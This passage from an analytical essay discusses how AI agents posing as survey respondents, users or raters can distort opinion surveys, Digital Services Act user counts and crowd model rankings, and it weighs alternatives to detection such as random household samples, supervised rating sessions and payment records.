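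This is mostly a problem for user counts. An opinion survey measures what people think, so an agent that invents answers is never a legitimate substitute for a respondent. But a respondent who cannot use a keyboard, for example, might dictate answers to an agent, and a detector could easily reject that person's real opinions.

The incentives also differ from those in advertising. A company just above the Digital Services Act's user threshold gains by undercounting its users, so its auditor has to check the accounts it removed as carefully as those it kept. In that audit, planting known people to see whether the company wrongly removes them is as important as planting known agents.

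Advertising also supplies far more data. A vendor sees billions of impressions and can spot a pattern that recurs across hundreds of campaigns. A survey with 1,000 responses, 30 of them from agents, offers little data for finding such patterns. Panel companies can combine many surveys to find them, but then researchers depend on the companies that sell the respondents.

Agents also change faster than lists of them. The industry updates its bot list only once a month, while traffic from agents that click links or fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, according to HUMAN figures in Fortune (2026). HUMAN sells bot detection, and the growth began from a small base. Ad fraudsters had to pay for most improvements to their botnets, but someone with a survey agent gets a better one whenever an AI company releases a new model, so a detector's test results may be of little use six months later.

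### Doing without detection

Some questions can be answered without sorting agents from people. To find out how many adults use a chatbot, a government can survey a random sample. If 30% of 1,500 adults say they use it, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. In a country of 200 million adults, that means 60 million users, give or take 4.6 million. If the company reports 90 million accounts, it has to explain the difference, which could come from teenagers, duplicate accounts or agents.

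This check has its own errors because people forget which services they used, many of those invited don't respond, and a sample of 1,500 is too small to track a minor product. But an agent can't add itself to the sample, which is drawn from a list of home addresses.

For ratings, a developer could bring people into a supervised room and compare their choices with the crowd's. With 2,000 comparisons between the same two models, the standard error would be about 8 rating points, or somewhat more if each person made many comparisons. That is just small enough to detect the 17-point false lead that agents with 5% of the votes produced in the earlier example. Supervising millions of ratings would be too expensive, and people who can come to a test room are not typical of all users, so supervised ratings would work better as an occasional check on the crowd's ratings than as a replacement. In-person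 surveys have the same strengths and drawbacks.

Payment records are the simplest protection against cheap fake accounts. At $20 a month, a million fake subscribers would cost $20 million a month. But the records leave out free users, and Adler and colleagues warn that charging for access excludes people who can't afford it. Virtual cards also let one person appear as several customers, and a subscriber may be letting an agent use the account.
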